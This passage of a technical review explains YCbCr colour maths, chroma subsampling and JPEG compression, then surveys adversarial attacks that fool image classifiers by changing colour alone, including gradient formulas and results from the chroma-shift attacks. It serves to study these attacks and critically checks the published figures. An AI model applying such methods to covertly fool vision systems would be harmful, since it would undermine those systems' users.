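Because the equations are linear, the original colour of the pixel drops out of the calculation until the rounding and clipping. Writing Δ for a change,

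ΔR = 1.402ΔCr

ΔG = −0.34414ΔCb − 0.71414ΔCr

ΔB = 1.772ΔCb

A program can therefore skip the conversion and add these amounts directly to the RGB values. A chroma perturbation is an RGB perturbation whose red, green and blue parts satisfy a fixed relationship.

### YUV, YCbCr and YIQ

Many papers write "YUV" when they mean YCbCr. The video engineer Charles Poynton clarified the terms in a 1992 note, *Introduction To Video Colour Spaces*. YUV, YCbCr and YIQ share the same luma, and their colour differences vary only in scale, apart from a rotation in YIQ. *RGB-YUV Conversion* defines true YUV with U = 0.492 × (blue − luma) and V = 0.877 × (red − luma). Those factors come from analogue television, which had to combine brightness and colour into one signal. YIQ, which American analogue television used, rotates the U and V axes by 33 degrees. Poynton (2008), in *YUV and luminance considered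 harmful*, calls YIQ obsolete except for very limited use with old video signals.

The chroma scale matters when comparing perturbations. Ten levels of U change blue by 20.3, while ten levels of Cb change it by 17.7. Ten levels of V change red by 11.4, while ten levels of Cr change it by 14.0. *The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI* used the true YUV matrices from the machine-learning library TensorFlow, whereas Pestana and colleagues used the JPEG equations, so "ten levels of chroma" would mean a different change of colour in each.

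### When encoder and decoder disagree

JPEG took its weights from the television standard BT.601, *Studio encoding parameters of digital television* (2011), whose first version dates from 1982. It is published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. High-definition television follows another ITU standard, BT.709, *Parameter values for the HDTV standards for production and international programme exchange* (2015). Its weights are 0.2126 for red, 0.7152 for green and 0.0722 for blue, and its divisors are 1.8556 for Cb and 1.5748 for Cr.

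The two standards also use a narrower range of values than JPEG. Black is at 16 and white at 235, and chroma runs from 16 to 240, which leaves a margin for signals that overshoot. JPEG uses all 256 levels. A decoder that assumes the wrong weights or the wrong range gets the wrong colours:

| Decoder assumes | Brick pixel becomes | Effect of raising Cb by 10 on R, G, B | Change in JPEG luma |
|---|---|---|---|
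| JPEG (correct) | 180, 90, 70 | 0, −3.4, +17.7 | 0 |
| BT.709 weights, full range | 188, 98, 68 | 0, −1.9, +18.6 | +1.0 |
| BT.601 weights, studio range | 189, 87, 64 | 0, −3.9, +20.2 | 0 |

*Results of decoding the brick pixel's JPEG luma and chroma, with rounding only at the end.*

Using the wrong weights changes the brick pixel by 8 levels in two channels, the most a common perturbation budget allows. It also upsets the balance between green and blue, so a change meant to affect only chroma also alters luma. Grey pixels are unaffected because their chroma is zero, so a test on a greyscale picture would miss the mistake. Poynton (1998), in *Merging computing with studio video*, warns of "dramatic color errors" when software moves data between two sets of weights without converting it. Video files can include codes, defined by ITU (2024), that identify how to interpret the data, but these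 help only if the program reads them.

A subtler error affects code that works with decimals from 0 to 1, as most machine-learning code does. VirtualDub's *0.5 != 128/255*, a post from the makers of a video editor, notes that programmers often use 0.5 as the centre of chroma instead of the correct 128/255, or about 0.502. With the JPEG equations, this error turns a grey of 128, 128, 128 into 129, 127, 129, which gives the whole picture a very faint magenta cast. The cast is harmless to a viewer, but it is about as large as the weakest perturbations.

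### How rounding and clipping change luma

After rounding, the altered brick pixel is 180, 87, 88. Its luma is 114.92, about 0.3 higher than before. Rounding moves each channel by at most half a level and the luma weights add up to 1, so the resulting change in luma is also at most half a level. If the three rounding errors are independent, the change is typically about 0.2.

Rounding error makes up a larger share of a faint change than of a ten-level one. Raising Cb by 1 should add 1.77 to blue and take 0.34 from green. After rounding, blue rises by 2 and green stays the same, so luma rises by 0.23. A program can try neighbouring whole numbers and keep the best. For the brick pixel, RGB values of 179, 87, 88 bring luma back to within 0.01 of the original but lower Cr by about 0.7.

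Rounding the luma and chroma values does more damage. Without any deliberate change, the brick pixel converts to 115, 103, 175 and comes back as 181, 90, 71. According to Poynton, an 8-bit conversion to studio YCbCr loses three-quarters of the available colours. JPEG's full-range version loses about as many, because only about 24% of the possible combinations of Y, Cb and Cr correspond to a real RGB colour. The rest describe impossible pixels, such as one with the luma of white and the chroma of pure blue. Pure blue has a Cb of 255.5, just above the maximum, so the encoder must clamp it to 255 and the pixel comes back with a blue value of 254.

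Clipping can change luma by much more than half a level. Raising Cb by 10 in a pale sky pixel of 200, 220, 250 would bring blue to 268, but blue is clipped at 255 while green still drops to 217, so luma falls by 1.2. The same change turns white into 255, 252, 255, which lowers luma by 1.8, and turns black into 0, 0, 18, which raises it by 2.1. On a scanned page, the paper would darken slightly and the letters would lighten. The error can be larger in saturated colours. Raising Cr by 10 in pure yellow leaves red at 255 and lowers green by 7, so luma falls by 4.1.

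To deal with out-of-range colours, the ITU recommends in BT.601 limiting the luma and chroma values before converting them to RGB, which can reduce only saturation, preserving brightness and hue. For a perturbation, this means shrinking the chroma change until every RGB channel is in range. The sky pixel's blue can rise by 5 levels, so its Cb can rise by 2.8. Pure white is the only colour with a luma of 255, and pure black is the only one with a luma of 0, so a perturbation confined to chroma cannot change either.

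### Constant luma is not constant luminance

A perturbation that leaves luma unchanged can still change how much light the screen emits. Image files store gamma-encoded values, which Poynton compares to the square root of the light's intensity. To compute luminance, a program must undo that encoding before taking a weighted sum. Luma is the weighted sum of the encoded values themselves. Television engineers adopted this shortcut in 1953 for the American colour system, and JPEG inherited it.

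Suppose a pixel in the red frame of a bicycle has RGB values of 220, 40, 40. Lowering Cr by 10 makes it 206, 47, 40, and luma barely changes, from 93.8 to 93.7. But on a standard computer display, the pixel's luminance falls by about 9%. One step of red near 220 changes the red light, as a fraction of its maximum, almost eight times as much as one step of green near 40 changes the green light. The seven added steps of green therefore don't make up for the light lost from fourteen steps of red.

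Poynton (1997), in *Errors due to nonconstant luminance*, describes how the colour-difference channels carry some of the brightness, and carry more of it the further a colour is from grey. Near grey, this effect is smallest when the luma weights equal those for true luminance. JPEG's weights no longer match, because the luminance weights for a modern display are those of BT.709. This mismatch is the main reason the same ten-level cut in Cr makes a mid-grey pixel about 4% brighter. It also accounts for nearly all of the 4% difference in light between the pinkish and greenish columns of the grey picture discussed earlier, with gamma encoding contributing very little.

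Calculating the change in linear light would hold luminance constant instead. In the red pixel, green would then have to rise by about 23 levels to make up for the lost red, and luma would rise by about 9. Luma and luminance cannot both stay constant with this cut in red and no change in blue. Luminance is the better guide for hiding a change from people because it is closer to the light-dark signal in the eye. A perturbation designed in YCbCr is most likely to be noticed in vivid colours, where luma and luminance differ most.

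### What an RGB budget does to chroma

If each RGB channel can change by at most 8 levels, a luma-only change can use all 8, because adding 8 to red, green and blue raises luma by 8. Chroma-only changes must be smaller. Blue changes by 1.772 times as much as Cb, so Cb can change by at most 8 / 1.772 = 4.5 levels. Red changes by 1.402 times as much as Cr, which limits Cr to 5.7. Green stays within its limit, changing by at most 5.6 even when Cb and Cr both change by their maximum amounts.

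Raising blue by 8 and lowering red and green by 8 would move Cb by the full 8 levels, but it would also cut luma by 6.2, when the aim is to leave luma unchanged.

The budget is therefore tightest on Cb, the channel closest to the blue-yellow signal, in which people see the least fine detail. It can rule out a fine blue-yellow pattern that nobody would notice while allowing a luma pattern that many people would notice. Pestana and colleagues set the budgets for two of their attacks between 0.01 and 0.04 of the full scale. Even the largest, about 10 levels, would let Cb change by less than 6 levels with luma fixed, so an experiment that gives luma and chroma the same RGB budget allows them different amounts of change.

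The Euclidean norm treats luma and chroma changes more equally. Changing a pixel's luma by 10 levels moves it a distance of 17.3 in RGB space, compared with 18.1 for 10 levels of Cb and 15.7 for 10 levels of Cr. Another option is to set separate limits on Cb and Cr. The RGB change will then be large by the usual standard, as the 18-level change in the brick pixel's blue is, so a fair comparison needs some measure of what people can see.

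### What the model receives

Converting an image to YCbCr and back does not hide a perturbation from a model that takes RGB input. The conversion only changes the coordinates used to describe each colour. Apart from rounding and clipping, it loses no information, so the model still receives the whole perturbation, and doubling a chroma change doubles the resulting RGB change.

Whether the model responds is a separate matter. The first layer of a typical image network computes weighted sums of red, green and blue over small patches. If a filter's weights at some position are a, b and c, a chroma change there alters its output by

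ΔCb(1.772c − 0.344b) + ΔCr(1.402a − 0.714b)

This is zero for every chroma change only if a, b and c are proportional to the luma weights. A filter that weights the three channels equally still responds, since it gives green less weight than luma does and blue far more. A model that first converts its input to greyscale with the JPEG weights would receive almost none of the perturbation, only the luma changes caused by rounding and clipping.

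*The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI* explains the failure of its luma-free attack differently, suggesting that the conversion between RGB and YUV "acts as a hash function" and so weakens the perturbation. But a hash function gives unrelated outputs for similar inputs, which a linear, invertible conversion cannot do. A more likely cause is that the attack set the luma part of the perturbation to zero, which, unlike the conversion, cannot be undone.

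To remove the luma part of a perturbation, we subtract the luma change from all three channels. Suppose the fast gradient sign method has a budget of 8 per channel. At a pixel where it raises red, green and blue by 8, luma also rises by 8, so the subtraction removes the whole perturbation. At a pixel where it raises red and green by 8 and lowers blue by 8, luma rises by 6.2. The remaining changes are +1.8, +1.8 and −14.2, and the change in blue exceeds the budget.

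An attacker can avoid this by working out from the start how the model's error depends on chroma. If g is the gradient, meaning the rate at which the error grows as each value rises, then

g(Cb) = 1.772g(B) − 0.344g(G)

g(Cr) = 1.402g(R) − 0.714g(G)

Changing Cb and Cr in the directions these gradients give raises the error, at least for small steps, without changing luma. The attacker can recalculate the gradients after each step, so the attack can search among chroma changes instead of keeping only the chroma part of an ordinary perturbation.

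## What chroma subsampling and JPEG keep and what they destroy

Saving an image as a JPEG often removes part of a chroma perturbation, so a model does not receive all of it. A finer colour pattern is harder for people to see, but less of it survives compression.

### Storing fewer colour samples

Chroma subsampling keeps a luma value for every pixel but makes neighbouring pixels share chroma values. Each format's name describes a strip of pixels four wide and two high. In 4:2:0, the 4 is the strip's width, the 2 is the number of Cb values in the top row, and the 0 means the bottom row adds none. Cr works the same way. The 4:2:2 format halves only the horizontal chroma resolution, and 4:4:4 keeps full chroma resolution.

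Suppose the Cb values in one strip are 100, 104, 120, 140 in the top row and 102, 106, 124, 136 in the bottom row. An encoder that averages neighbours stores the following:

| Format | Cb, top row | Cb, bottom row | Y, Cb and Cr values for the eight pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:4:4 | 100, 104, 120, 140 | 102, 106, 124, 136 | 24 |
| 4:2:2 | 102, 130 | 104, 130 | 16 |
| 4:2:0 | 103, 130 | none | 12 |

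The 4:2:0 format halves the data before any other compression begins. It is the usual choice for JPEG photographs and most video, but the quality setting can change it. For example, ImageMagick, the program used in *Does lossy image compression affect racial bias within face recognition?* (Yucer, Poyser and colleagues, 2022), stops subsampling chroma above quality 90.

Subsampling can change brightness too. In one-pixel stripes of pure red and black, averaging gives both colours the same dull red chroma. The black pixels then decode to negative green and blue values, which the decoder clips to 0. This leaves them at RGB (89, 0, 0) and raises their luma from 0 to 27.

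### From pixels to a JPEG file

Subsampling is an early step in a longer process, which dos Santos, Sebe and Almeida describe in *CNNs for JPEGs* (2023):

1. The encoder converts RGB to Y, Cb and Cr.
2. It subsamples Cb and Cr, unless the format is 4:4:4.
3. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and subtracts 128 from every value.
4. It applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites each block as a sum of 64 cosine patterns, from coarse to fine.
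5. It quantises the result, dividing each pattern's coefficient by a step size from a table and rounding to a whole number.
6. It packs the whole numbers into the file without further loss.

The decoder multiplies the whole numbers by the step sizes, reverses the DCT, enlarges the chroma channels to full size and converts the result to RGB. Apart from small rounding errors, only subsampling and quantisation lose information.

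For a block with values f(x, y), the coefficient of the pattern with cosine number u across and v down is

F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

where C(0) is 1/√2 and C is 1 otherwise. F(0, 0) is eight times the block's average. Cosine number u repeats every 16/u samples. Under 4:2:0, a chroma block covers 16 by 16 pixels of the picture, so the same cosine repeats every 32/u pixels.

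With a step size of 24, a coefficient of 55 becomes 2, because 55/24 is about 2.3, and the decoder restores it as 48. Any coefficient smaller than 12 becomes 0. The JPEG standard includes an example table of step sizes for luma and another for chroma. The common library libjpeg uses these step sizes at quality 50 and halves them at quality 75. Bahat and Michaeli warn in *What's in the Image?* (2020) that other programs may interpret the quality number differently. Each file therefore contains the tables its decoder needs.

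| Cosine number across | Luma step | Chroma step | Chroma cycle at 4:2:0 (pixels) | Weakest Cb wave to survive at quality 75 (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 17 | flat tint | 0.6 |
| 1 | 11 | 18 | 32 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 10 | 24 | 16 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 16 | 47 | 10.7 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 24 | 99 | 8 | 4.8 |
| 7 | 61 | 99 | 4.6 | 5.7 |

*Example step sizes for patterns that vary only from left to right. The last column assumes a flat background, a wave that lines up with the block, and an encoder that averages neighbours.*

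Comparing the rows understates the difference between luma and chroma, because a chroma block covers twice as many pixels in each direction. A pattern that repeats every 8 pixels is cosine 2 in luma, where the step is 10, but cosine 4 in chroma, where the step is 99. JPEG therefore stores it about ten times more coarsely in chroma.

A budget of 8 levels limits a chroma-only change in Cb to 4.5, which the table shows is too small for some patterns to survive. At quality 75 on a flat background, JPEG completely removes a smooth Cb wave of that height if it repeats every 8 pixels, but a wave that repeats every 16 pixels needs a height of only 1.1 to survive.

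The effect of a tiny change is less predictable in textured areas, where a coefficient near a rounding boundary may jump by a whole step while another may not move. If no coefficient crosses a boundary, the original and altered pictures produce identical compressed data, and no decoder can recover the difference. Bahat and Michaeli demonstrate this ambiguity with a badly compressed picture of a digital clock. Their software reconstructed one digit as both a 7 and a 2, and both versions matched the file exactly.

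### A checkerboard and a broad wave

Suppose someone changes the Cb values of a flat grey picture in a checkerboard pattern, adding 10 to one pixel and subtracting 10 from the next. Every 2 by 2 square then contains two raised and two lowered values, so the changes average to zero. Under 4:2:0 the encoder stores plain grey, and the pattern is lost even at the highest quality setting. 4:2:2 also removes it, because the changes cancel within each horizontal pair.

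Under 4:4:4, the checkerboard reaches the quantisation step. At quality 75, quantisation rounds every coefficient to zero except the one for the finest pattern in both directions, which leaves the checkerboard at about half its original strength. A checkerboard weaker than 3.8 levels is removed completely.

A smooth wave that repeats every 16 pixels survives much better. From peak to trough, a wave of height 10 has the values 9.8, 8.3, 5.6, 2.0, −2.0, −5.6, −8.3 and −9.8. Averaging pairs gives 9.1, 3.8, −3.8 and −9.1, which is the same wave at half the resolution and 98% of the height. Quantisation at quality 75 then happens to round the wave's coefficient up, so the wave decodes at a height of about 10.6. At quality 50, it decodes at a height of 8.5.

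This survival factor of 98% comes from a general rule. In a row of N samples, numbered from 0, cosine number k has the value cos(πk(2n + 1)/2N) at sample n. The average of samples 2m and 2m + 1 is

½[cos(πk(4m + 1)/2N) + cos(πk(4m + 3)/2N)] = cos(πk/2N) · cos(πk(2m + 1)/N)

because the average of cos(a − b) and cos(a + b) is cos a · cos b. The last term is cosine number k in a row of N/2 samples. Averaging therefore keeps the cosine's shape and multiplies its height by cos(πk/2N). A pattern that varies in both directions loses height along each axis, so its two factors multiply.

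| Cosine number in 16 pixels | Cycle (pixels) | Survival factor | What the eight averaged samples contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0.995 | cosine 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.981 | cosine 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.924 | cosine 4 |
| 7 | 4.6 | 0.773 | cosine 7 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.707 | nothing: every sample is zero |
| 12 | 2.7 | 0.383 | cosine 4, upside down |
| 15 | 2.1 | 0.098 | cosine 1, upside down |

The last two rows show aliasing, in which a pattern too fine for the new resolution appears as a coarser one. Eight samples can represent only cosines 0 to 7. Above that limit, cosine k takes the same values as an upside-down cosine 16 − k, so stripes that repeat every 2.7 pixels become stripes that repeat every 8. If the original stripes had a height of 10, the false ones have a height of 3.8, which would survive quantisation at quality 90 but not at quality 75. A published backdoor trigger uses cosines 15 and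 31 of a 32-pixel block, and these cosines have factors of 0.74 and 0.05 along each axis.

Ordinary photographs contain very little colour detail that fine. Bahat and Michaeli transformed the chroma of 100 photographs in blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and found that, on average, 99.99998% of each block's energy lay in the low-frequency quarter of the coefficients, which 4:2:0 can represent. That figure includes each block's average colour, which accounts for most of the energy. The photographs were also distributed as JPEGs, so earlier compression may already have removed some fine colour detail. Even so, they differ greatly from the checkerboard, which has more than 99% of its energy outside that quarter.

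A pattern near the limit may survive or vanish depending on where it starts. Stripes two pixels wide, with Cb values of +10, +10, −10, −10, survive averaging intact if each averaged pair of pixels falls within one stripe. If the stripes shift by one pixel, every pair averages to zero. An attacker can align the pattern before saving the file, but a website that crops one column of pixels from the left edge before recompressing the image would misalign the pattern.

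Encoders also differ in how they subsample. Yucer and colleagues describe a method that gives every pixel in a 2 by 2 square the chroma of its top-left pixel. This would turn the checkerboard into a uniform tint of 10 levels instead of removing it. Another method keeps only the low-frequency quarter of the DCT coefficients. Bahat and Michaeli found that on photographs this gave almost the same result as ordinary subsampling (the PSNR between the two was 88.9 decibels). The choice can matter more for a perturbation, because the DCT method would keep the full height of cosine 7 instead of 77% of it.

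### Why one file can decode to different pixels

The JPEG standard does not require all decoders to produce identical values, as *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) notes. Decoders can differ, for example, in chroma upsampling, which enlarges the stored chroma to match the luma.

A simple decoder copies each chroma value to every pixel that shares it. A smooth one blends neighbouring values, typically giving the nearest a weight of three-quarters and the next nearest a quarter. Suppose a row's stored Cb changes from 100 to 140 at the edge of an object. The simple decoder produces 100, 100, 140, 140, while the smooth one produces 100, 110, 130, 140. At each of the two pixels beside the edge, the decoders' outputs differ by 10 levels of Cb, or about 18 levels of blue, which is more than twice a perturbation budget of 8.

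The 16-pixel wave changes more gradually, so the two methods differ by at most 1.9 levels of Cb. If we ignore quantisation, subsampling and copying leave about 96% of the wave's height but add small stair-steps. Smooth upsampling leaves about 92% and avoids most of the steps.

Decoders must also know where each chroma sample belongs, which is called chroma siting. JPEG puts it at the centre of the 2 by 2 square, while MPEG-2 and later video formats usually put it at the left edge. A program that confuses the two conventions moves all the colour sideways by half a pixel. For a 16-pixel wave of height 10, this shift changes Cb by up to 2 levels. Aydin and colleagues used a larger, deliberate chroma shift as an attack.

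Rounding and arithmetic shortcuts add smaller differences throughout the picture. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) reports that libraries use these shortcuts to speed up the inverse DCT, which takes up most of the computation in decoding.

*SysNoise* measures how differences between JPEG decoders affect models. A ResNet-50 image classifier trained on pictures decoded by the Pillow library was 76.43% accurate on pictures decoded by Pillow or OpenCV, but 75.31% accurate on those decoded by FFmpeg. A classifier trained with FFmpeg scored 76.32% with FFmpeg and about 75.7% with each of the other two. Pillow and OpenCV usually use the same JPEG library, which would explain why their results match. The paper attributes the differences to the inverse DCT, but FFmpeg usually converts subsampled chroma to RGB in a separate step, so upsampling may have contributed. Choosing a decoder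 at random for each training step almost eliminated the differences and kept accuracy above 76.4% with all three.

The same paper also tested a conversion from RGB to YUV and back with software for Huawei's AI chips. Convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, lost between 0.05 and 0.26 percentage points of accuracy. Vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and compare them, lost 0.46 to 0.93 points in the ViT family and about 1.0 to 1.2 in Swin. Most of the pixel differences were at edges and corners, where chroma subsampling does the most damage, and the chips' usual image format does store chroma at 4:2:0.

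Changing the decoder lowered object detectors' mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, by at most 0.04 points. But all these tests used ordinary pictures, and a perturbation that an attacker has tuned against one decoder's exact output could be more fragile.

### What models lose when colour loses detail

If classifiers used fine colour heavily, subsampling should noticeably lower their accuracy. Dos Santos and colleagues tested this on 12 broad categories, such as bird, bottle and vehicle, drawn from the ImageNet collection. Their networks read JPEG's DCT coefficients instead of RGB pixels. All three networks were most accurate with 4:4:4 and least accurate with 4:2:0, a difference of 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points, with 4:2:2 in between. The 4:4:4 files took up 54% more space.

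The test set had almost 54,000 images, so those differences are unlikely to be due to which pictures were chosen. However, accuracy can also vary between training runs, and the team does not report repeated runs. The original files were already 4:2:0, so saving them as 4:4:4 could not restore the colour detail they had lost. Shrinking a picture first can partly reduce this problem, because each new pixel covers a larger area of the original and the remaining colour detail is finer relative to the pixels.

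Even removing all colour may reduce a classifier's performance only slightly. Dos Santos and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, in which a network using luma and chroma scored 74.82% and a version using luma alone scored 73.25%. Removing only the finest chroma detail is therefore unlikely to lower the score by much more than 1.6 points on average.

Colour matters more when categories look alike. In *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024), Salamah, Zheng and colleagues put a JPEG-like layer in front of a classifier and trained the layer's step sizes along with the network. They compared the three formats on datasets of similar-looking species and breeds, averaging three runs each time.

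| Dataset and network | 4:2:0 | 4:2:2 | 4:4:4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 58.00 | 58.11 | 58.81 |
| Birds, DenseNet-121 | 60.55 | 61.51 | 61.32 |
| Dogs, ResNet-18 | 65.57 | 65.64 | 65.57 |
| Dogs, DenseNet-121 | 68.90 | 69.85 | 69.67 |
| Flowers, ResNet-18 | 67.58 | 67.75 | 68.76 |
| Flowers, DenseNet-121 | 68.01 | 68.79 | 72.22 |

*Accuracy in per cent, from Salamah and colleagues.*

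On a fourth dataset, of pets, DenseNet-121 did slightly better with 4:2:0. Salamah and colleagues find no format clearly best but note that 4:4:4 and 4:2:2 generally beat 4:2:0. They conclude that colour matters more to networks than to people. The only large gap is 4.2 points, for DenseNet-121 on flowers, where colour is an obvious clue to the species. Most other gaps are a point or less, and several are within the variation between runs.

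Software often shrinks a photograph before the model receives it, so these results do not show that models use colour too fine for people to see. If a 4,000 by 3,000 photograph is shrunk until its short side is 256 pixels, the finest remaining colour stripes repeat about every 23 original pixels, or 1.6 cycles per degree on the desktop monitor described earlier. Applying 4:2:0 to the small picture therefore removes colour detail that people can easily see in the original at full size.

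The face-recognition study by Yucer and colleagues also concerns fairly coarse colour. At JPEG quality 5, switching from 4:2:0 to 4:4:4 reduced false matches in every group they studied, with groups based on features such as skin tone and eyelid shape. The false-match rate also varied less between groups. Its standard deviation fell from 3.91 to 3.28 with one training set and from 0.91 to 0.81 with another. The abstract presents the larger reduction, about 16%, as an improvement in the false-match rate, but it is a reduction in the spread between groups.

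Quality 5 is an extreme setting, at which one model's average accuracy fell from 94.76% to 66.47%. Its chroma steps are about ten times the standard ones, so even a broad Cb wave must be about 16 levels high to survive, and most chroma blocks become a single flat colour. Each flat patch covers 16 by 16 pixels under 4:2:0, but only 8 by 8 under 4:4:4. The improvement probably came from the smaller patches, a difference people could also see. The team also found more even accuracy with full-resolution chroma at quality 75, a much more common setting.

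A model that loses little accuracy when fine colour detail is removed can still be sensitive to that detail. Accuracy tests measure how much the model needs the colour detail in photographs, whereas an attacker searches for whichever pattern affects the model most. Fine detail can influence a network. When dos Santos and colleagues kept only the 32 finest of the 64 DCT coefficients in each channel, accuracy on the 12 categories was still 90.67%, compared with 94.53% for the 32 coarsest. Those coefficients included luma, so the test does not show how much of the information came from colour.

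None of these experiments covers the large multimodal models now in wide use. Many of those models process images with vision transformers, so the losses that *SysNoise* found in ViT and Swin may predict their sensitivity to colour errors better than the smaller losses in convolutional networks.

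## Fooling a classifier by changing colour alone

Researchers have fooled image classifiers by changing only a picture's colour, and viewers often missed the change. Most of this evidence dates from 2018 to 2023, and the most detailed experiments used two classifiers designed in 2015, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. Researchers who attack newer models have usually let brightness change as well.

### Confining the search to chroma

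These attacks are mostly white-box: the attacker has a copy of the model and can calculate how each input value affects its output. The attacker saves the picture's luma so that it stays fixed, then works backwards through the model and the colour conversion to find how the error depends on each chroma value. The attacker moves the chroma a small step in the direction that raises the error, recombines it with the saved luma and repeats, stopping when the model gives a wrong answer or after a set number of steps. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance and changes the chroma to make the model more likely to give that answer.

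Many attackers measure progress with a formula that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced in 2017:

f = max(Z_other − Z_target, −κ)

Z_target is the model's raw score for the chosen label, Z_other is the highest score of any other label, and κ is the margin by which the attacker wants Z_target to exceed Z_other. With κ = 0, the attack succeeds as soon as the chosen label has the highest score. With κ = 10, the model must assign that label about 22,000 times the probability of any other.

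The simplest way to use this loop is to add colour noise, changing each pixel's chroma independently. This works even on a grey picture, but neighbouring pixels can end up with unrelated colours. *Attack Type Agnostic Perceptual Enhancement of Adversarial Images* (Aksoy and Temizel, 2019) reworked the noise from existing attacks in YUV. *Adversarial Image Generation by Spatial Transformation in Perceptual Colorspaces* (Aydin and Temizel, 2023) reports that this method suppressed the luma noise, and that the chroma noise still fooled classifiers but left visible distortion. An earlier paper from the same group describes the method as suppressing the chroma noise instead, so it is unclear how much this result shows about chroma alone.

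The attacker can also move colours already in the picture, so that each pixel takes its chroma from its neighbours. Recolouring whole regions avoids speckle, but people see such broad changes well.

### Shifting colour by a pixel or less

Aydin and colleagues took the borrowing approach in their 2021 chroma-shift attack. They give every pixel (i, j) a small arrow (Δi, Δj), and the full set of arrows is called a flow field. The pixel keeps its own luma but takes its U and V values from the place the arrow points to. That place usually falls between pixels, so the program averages the four surrounding ones, giving the nearest the most weight:

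x′(i, j) = Σ x(m, n) · (1 − |m − (i + Δi)|) · (1 − |n − (j + Δj)|)

Here x is a chroma channel and the sum runs over the four pixels (m, n). This is called bilinear sampling. The result changes smoothly with the arrow, so the attacker can adjust the arrows by the same backward calculation as before.

Suppose a mid-grey pixel (128, 128, 128) lies beside the red bicycle frame (220, 40, 40). If the grey pixel's arrow points three-tenths of a pixel towards the frame, its chroma becomes 70% grey and 30% red. The pixel becomes a dull pink (166, 112, 112) with the same luma as before. Its red value rises by 38 levels, far beyond the usual budget of 8, although the colour has only bled slightly across an edge. Aydin and colleagues therefore set no RGB budget for the shift.

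They also tested a subpixel version, which passes the arrows through the tanh function to keep each component under one pixel. Each new chroma value is then an average of the pixel's own value and those of its immediate neighbours. In a patch of uniform colour, all those values are the same, so the attack can't change anything there, although adding colour noise could.

The team left out weakly coloured pictures. This removed 1,467 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories, and 97 of the 1,000 images from the NIPS 2017 competition, which are 299 pixels square. The classifiers were ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 and Inception-v3 for the NIPS images.

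| Attack | CIFAR-10: fooled | CIFAR-10: LPIPS | NIPS 2017: fooled | NIPS 2017: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chroma-shift, unrestricted | 98.1% | 0.009 | 96.1% | 0.009 |
| Chroma-shift, subpixel | 88.8% | 0.006 | 86.8% | 0.008 |
| stAdv (shifts brightness and colour) | 97.3% | 0.021 | 98.8% | 0.021 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 0.006 | 100% | 0.013 |
| PGD (many small steps) | 100% | 0.118 | not reported | not reported |
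| DeepFool | 100% | 0.151 | not reported | not reported |
| FGSM (one step) | 53.1% | 0.138 | not reported | not reported |

*Results from Aydin and colleagues. Lower LPIPS means that the altered picture looks more like the original to a neural network.*

The table captions label the CIFAR-10 attacks as untargeted and the NIPS attacks as targeted, while the text has them the other way round. The captions are probably right, because the paper's introduction links the NIPS images to a targeted-attack challenge.

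If every excluded picture counted as a failure, the unrestricted attack's success rates would fall from 98.1% to 83.7% and from 96.1% to 86.8%. The reduced rates are lower bounds, since the attack might have worked on some of the excluded pictures.

Chroma-shift's LPIPS distance is less than half that of stAdv, which moves brightness and colour together. Chroma-shift has a much smaller advantage over the attack by Carlini and Wagner. On CIFAR-10, their attack has the same LPIPS score as the subpixel version and fools the classifier every time. The distances cover only pictures that fooled the model, so an attack that fails on difficult pictures is scored only on the easier ones.

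LPIPS may also be unreliable for shifted pixels. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) used stAdv to fool LPIPS itself. Aydin and colleagues did not design their shifts to lower the LPIPS score, but a low score is still weaker evidence than a test with people.

They also attacked three classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist adversarial examples by training it on them. Unrestricted chroma-shift fooled the FGSM-trained model on 73% of pictures, against 66% for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 30% for stAdv. For the PGD-trained model, the figures were 67%, 68% and 27%. This suggests that training a model to resist small RGB changes does little to protect it from shifted colour, which is plausible because moving colour a short distance across a strong edge can change RGB values by several times as much.

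The result for the third model, which was trained on examples made with several other networks, is less informative. Chroma-shift fooled it 95% of the time, but plain FGSM fooled it 92% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the ordinary classifier. The attack settings may have differed between the two tests, but the third model seems to have had little resistance to attacks in general.

Neither chroma-shift paper describes rounding the altered pictures' pixel values to whole numbers or saving the pictures as JPEGs before testing them. An attack that only just succeeds could fail after either step.

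### How often viewers noticed

The same-or-different test described earlier used the first ten NIPS images. Each participant compared every original with an identical copy, a chroma-shifted copy and a stAdv copy, making 30 judgements.

| Right-hand picture | Judged "the same" |
|---|---|
| Identical copy | 87.0% |
| Chroma-shifted | 77.5% |
| stAdv | 50.5% |

Viewers also called 13.0% of the identical pairs different, so only part of the 22.5% for chroma-shifted pairs reflects real detection. If viewers answered as they did for identical pairs whenever they missed a change, they noticed the chroma shift in about 11% of pairs and the stAdv change in about 42%. d′, which measures how well viewers can see a difference separately from how readily they answer "different", is about 0.4 for chroma-shift and 1.1 for stAdv.

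The paper reports 77 participants and 1,860 judgements, but 77 people making 30 judgements each would give 2,310. A total of 1,860 would fit 62 people. The reported percentages, 87.01% and 77.53%, match 670 and 597 out of 770, which is a third of 2,310. No whole number out of 620, a third of 1,860, gives either percentage. The total of 1,860 is therefore probably the mistake, and the results in the table may well be sound.

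Using only ten pictures is a more serious weakness. More viewers would make the estimate for those ten more precise, but wouldn't show whether it holds for other pictures. A colour shift along one vivid edge might account for much of the detection, but the paper doesn't break down the answers by picture. It also doesn't report screen size or viewing distance.

The study's example is labelled as a subpixel shift, so the viewers probably saw the gentler version of the attack, which fooled the classifier 86.8% of the time on the same set of images. The 98.1% fooling rate comes from the unrestricted attack on much smaller pictures, so it should not be paired with the viewers' 77.5% "same" rate.

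### Trying the shift in YCbCr and CIELAB

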